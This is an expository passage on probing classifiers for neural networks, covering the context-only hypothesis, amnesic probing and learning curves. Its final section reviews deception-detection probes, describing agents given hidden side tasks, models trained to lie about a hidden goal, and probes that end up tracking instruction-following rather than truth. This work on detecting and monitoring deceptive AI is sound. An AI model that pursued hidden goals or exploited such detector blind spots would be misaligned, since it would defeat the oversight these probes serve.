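Even if a high score requires pre-training on ordinary text, the network may not represent grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, set out the context-only hypothesis, which is that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. For example, if a probe can tell from the vector for "love" that the previous word was "the", it can label "love" as a noun even if the vector contains no grammatical information.

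To show that this is plausible, they trained probes to name the words near a given word from that word's BERT vector, with 8,282 possible answers. Probes on the best layers named the next word 62.3% of the time, the previous word 51.2%, and words two and three places away 24.2% and 14.7%. Probes on BERT's embedding layer, where each vector depends only on one word and its position, were right between about 6% and 12% of the time.

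Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that an untrained copy can't be used to reject the hypothesis that a probe relies only on neighbouring words, because the copy differs from the trained network in more than grammar. Its random layers also mix in neighbouring words, but training can change which ones a vector records and how accurately. Suppose that a probe can name the next word 60% of the time from the trained network and 30% of the time from the untrained copy. A probe that relied entirely on neighbouring words would then label parts of speech better on the trained network, and the gap would look like evidence of grammar.

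Researchers can test whether training makes neighbouring words easier to identify by using probes to predict those words from both the trained and untrained networks. In Zhang and Bowman's study, the probes did better on the untrained LSTMs, so easier identification of the exact neighbours can't explain the gap in tagging.

This test does not rule out a weaker form of the hypothesis. A trained network may give similar vectors to words that follow "a" and words that follow "the", so that a probe needs fewer examples to learn what both have in common. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that recovering a similar word is often almost as useful as recovering the exact one. Whether information about the kinds of nearby words counts as grammar depends partly on how grammar is defined, and they argue that researchers have no clear way to distinguish a probe that extracts linguistic structure from one that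 learns the task.

They propose claiming only that a representation contains features that make a task easier or harder to learn. They recommend plotting accuracy against the number of training examples or hidden units, and examining the errors. In one experiment, the probe had to name the relation between two grammatically linked words. Probes on BERT's sixth layer did better than probes on the embedding layer with plenty of training examples, but worse with 1,024 or fewer. A brief look at the errors suggested that probes on the embedding layer were quicker to learn the easiest relations, such as that between a noun and its article, probably because words like "the" are easier to recognise there.

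Learning curves can mislead if the vectors have different widths, a problem that an untrained copy avoids because its vectors are as wide as the trained network's. ELMo's word layer has 512 numbers and its first LSTM layer has 1,024. When Kunz and Kuhlmann repeated the 512 numbers to fill 1,024 places, the word layer moved ahead of the LSTM layer on training sets of up to 2,048 examples, although the repetition added no information. With all the data, it scored only 72.9%, against 85.7% for the LSTM layer.

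### Whether the network uses the property

A probe shows that a property can be decoded from a network's activations, but the network may not use that property. Ravichander and colleagues found that sentence encoders retained properties they didn't need for the task they had learned. Comparing a network with an untrained copy can't show whether it uses a property, because the untrained copy can't perform the task.

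Researchers can instead remove the property from the trained network and see whether its predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's final layer. They first fitted a linear probe for the property. If the probe uses a direction w, the representation h becomes

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ = 0, so a probe can no longer learn from that direction. They fitted a new probe to the altered vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe did no better than always giving the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

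| | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech | Named entities | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label, % | 13.2 | 31.8 | 86.1 | 59.3 |
| Probe accuracy, % | 89.5 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 85.1 |
| Directions removed | 585 | 264 | 133 | 36 |
| Words predicted correctly before removal, % | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| After removing the property, % | 12.3 | 61.9 | 83.1 | 94.2 |
| After removing random directions, % | 56.5 | 89.7 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

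The probe identified with 85.1% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4 or 5. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the size of the drop, though six is too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

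The starting accuracy is so high because BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, accuracy was 57.0% before anything was removed. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%, while removing information about phrase starts lowered it by less than a point, so the contrast between the two properties holds whether or not the words are hidden.

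The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and other layers may still be able to use information in a nonlinear form. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of the information. The method can also remove information correlated with the property. To check for this, they supplied the correct labels alongside the altered vectors and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so they probably removed more than they intended in the second case.

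Removing hundreds of directions from a vector with 768 entries also does a lot of damage by itself. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and had to remove 765 directions to erase fine-grained part-of-speech information. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions lowered it to 4.9%. The same happened with grammatical relations, so for two of the three properties they tested, the drop was not evidence that BERT used the property.

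They then tried a gentler method called mean projection. For each label, it removes the direction from the average vector of all the other examples to the average vector of the examples with that label. Removing 45 directions for fine parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%. BERT's predictions therefore seem to depend on parts of speech, but the drop is 29 points rather than the 82 that Elazar and colleagues originally measured.

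### Why a zero gap does not show that training taught nothing

A probe tests one property in one form, so a network can learn a lot without producing a gap. SynFlowNet, for example, learned to build drug-like molecules even though it showed almost no gap on drug-likeness.

In Parra's experiment, the English models predicted people's brain responses during word-by-word reading no better than untrained networks did. Yet one of the English models preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair 64% of the time, compared with 53% to 55% for the corresponding code models and 50% for guessing. Training also changed the code models, even though their scores stayed close to those of untrained networks. In the models trained on machine code, for instance, nearly all the variation in the activations lay along two or three directions.

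Sinha and colleagues found a similar contrast between two trained networks. A linear probe for finding the word that each word depends on scored 66.5% both on the network trained on natural text and on the one trained on shuffled runs of four words. They then tested, without a probe, whether each network gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one. In "The books on the table are old", for example, a network that relies on the nearest noun would favour "is". The network trained on natural text was correct 91.2% of the time and the other 66.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

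The parsing probe may have missed the difference because most words depend on a word close by, and runs of four words preserve many of these links. The probe also had nearly 40,000 labelled sentences to learn about word order from. The verb test, by contrast, focuses on difficult sentences and gives the network no further training.

A gap can also be zero because both scores are close to the maximum, or because training made one useful feature easier to read and another harder.

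### Explaining a network and detecting deception

Some researchers use probes as detectors, for example to warn when a language model is lying. For a detector, held-out performance matters more than the gap, but knowing the source of the score helps predict where the detector will fail. A detector that relies on particular wording will probably stop working when the wording changes.

Papers on deception probes emphasise held-out performance. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports ROC-AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider this insufficient as a robust defence. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests probes on ten deception datasets separate from the training data.

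The main comparisons in two papers from autumn 2026 are with other detectors, not with untrained copies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. In one test environment, their best probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. This comparison suits a detector because developers need to know whether reading the activations works better than reading the text.

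Another of their experiments shows that the score depends on training, although it included no untrained copy. Two models denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have that goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. The probe separated the two sets of denials with a ROC-AUC of 0.995. This difference must come from the models' trained weights, because an untrained copy gives the same vectors for the same text, whichever model wrote it, and so could not distinguish a true denial from an identically worded lie.

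A probe can also depend on training and still detect something other than its intended target. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. In one test, the language model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it. One probe had separated true answers from role-played falsehoods with a ROC-AUC of 0.906. On this test it scored 0.032, so it nearly always rated the false answer as more truthful. It seems to have detected whether the model was following instructions.

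An untrained copy would probably not have revealed this mistake. Pre-training and later training may well make it easier to read whether an answer follows instructions, in which case the probe would have a large gap while detecting the wrong property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how such a probe can arise. If every training example calls for a truthful answer, the true answer is always also the expected one, and the probe could be tracking either.

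Test data can separate the two only if it includes cases where they differ. Von Klinski and colleagues added such cases to the training data for their own probe, which then scored 1.000 on the formatting test. They expect other confusions to remain. One published probe reads a model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied. On the language model Gemma 4, this probe had near-perfect scores on all three of their tests for confusions, but it scored only 0.171 when the true and false answers both followed an instruction to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.
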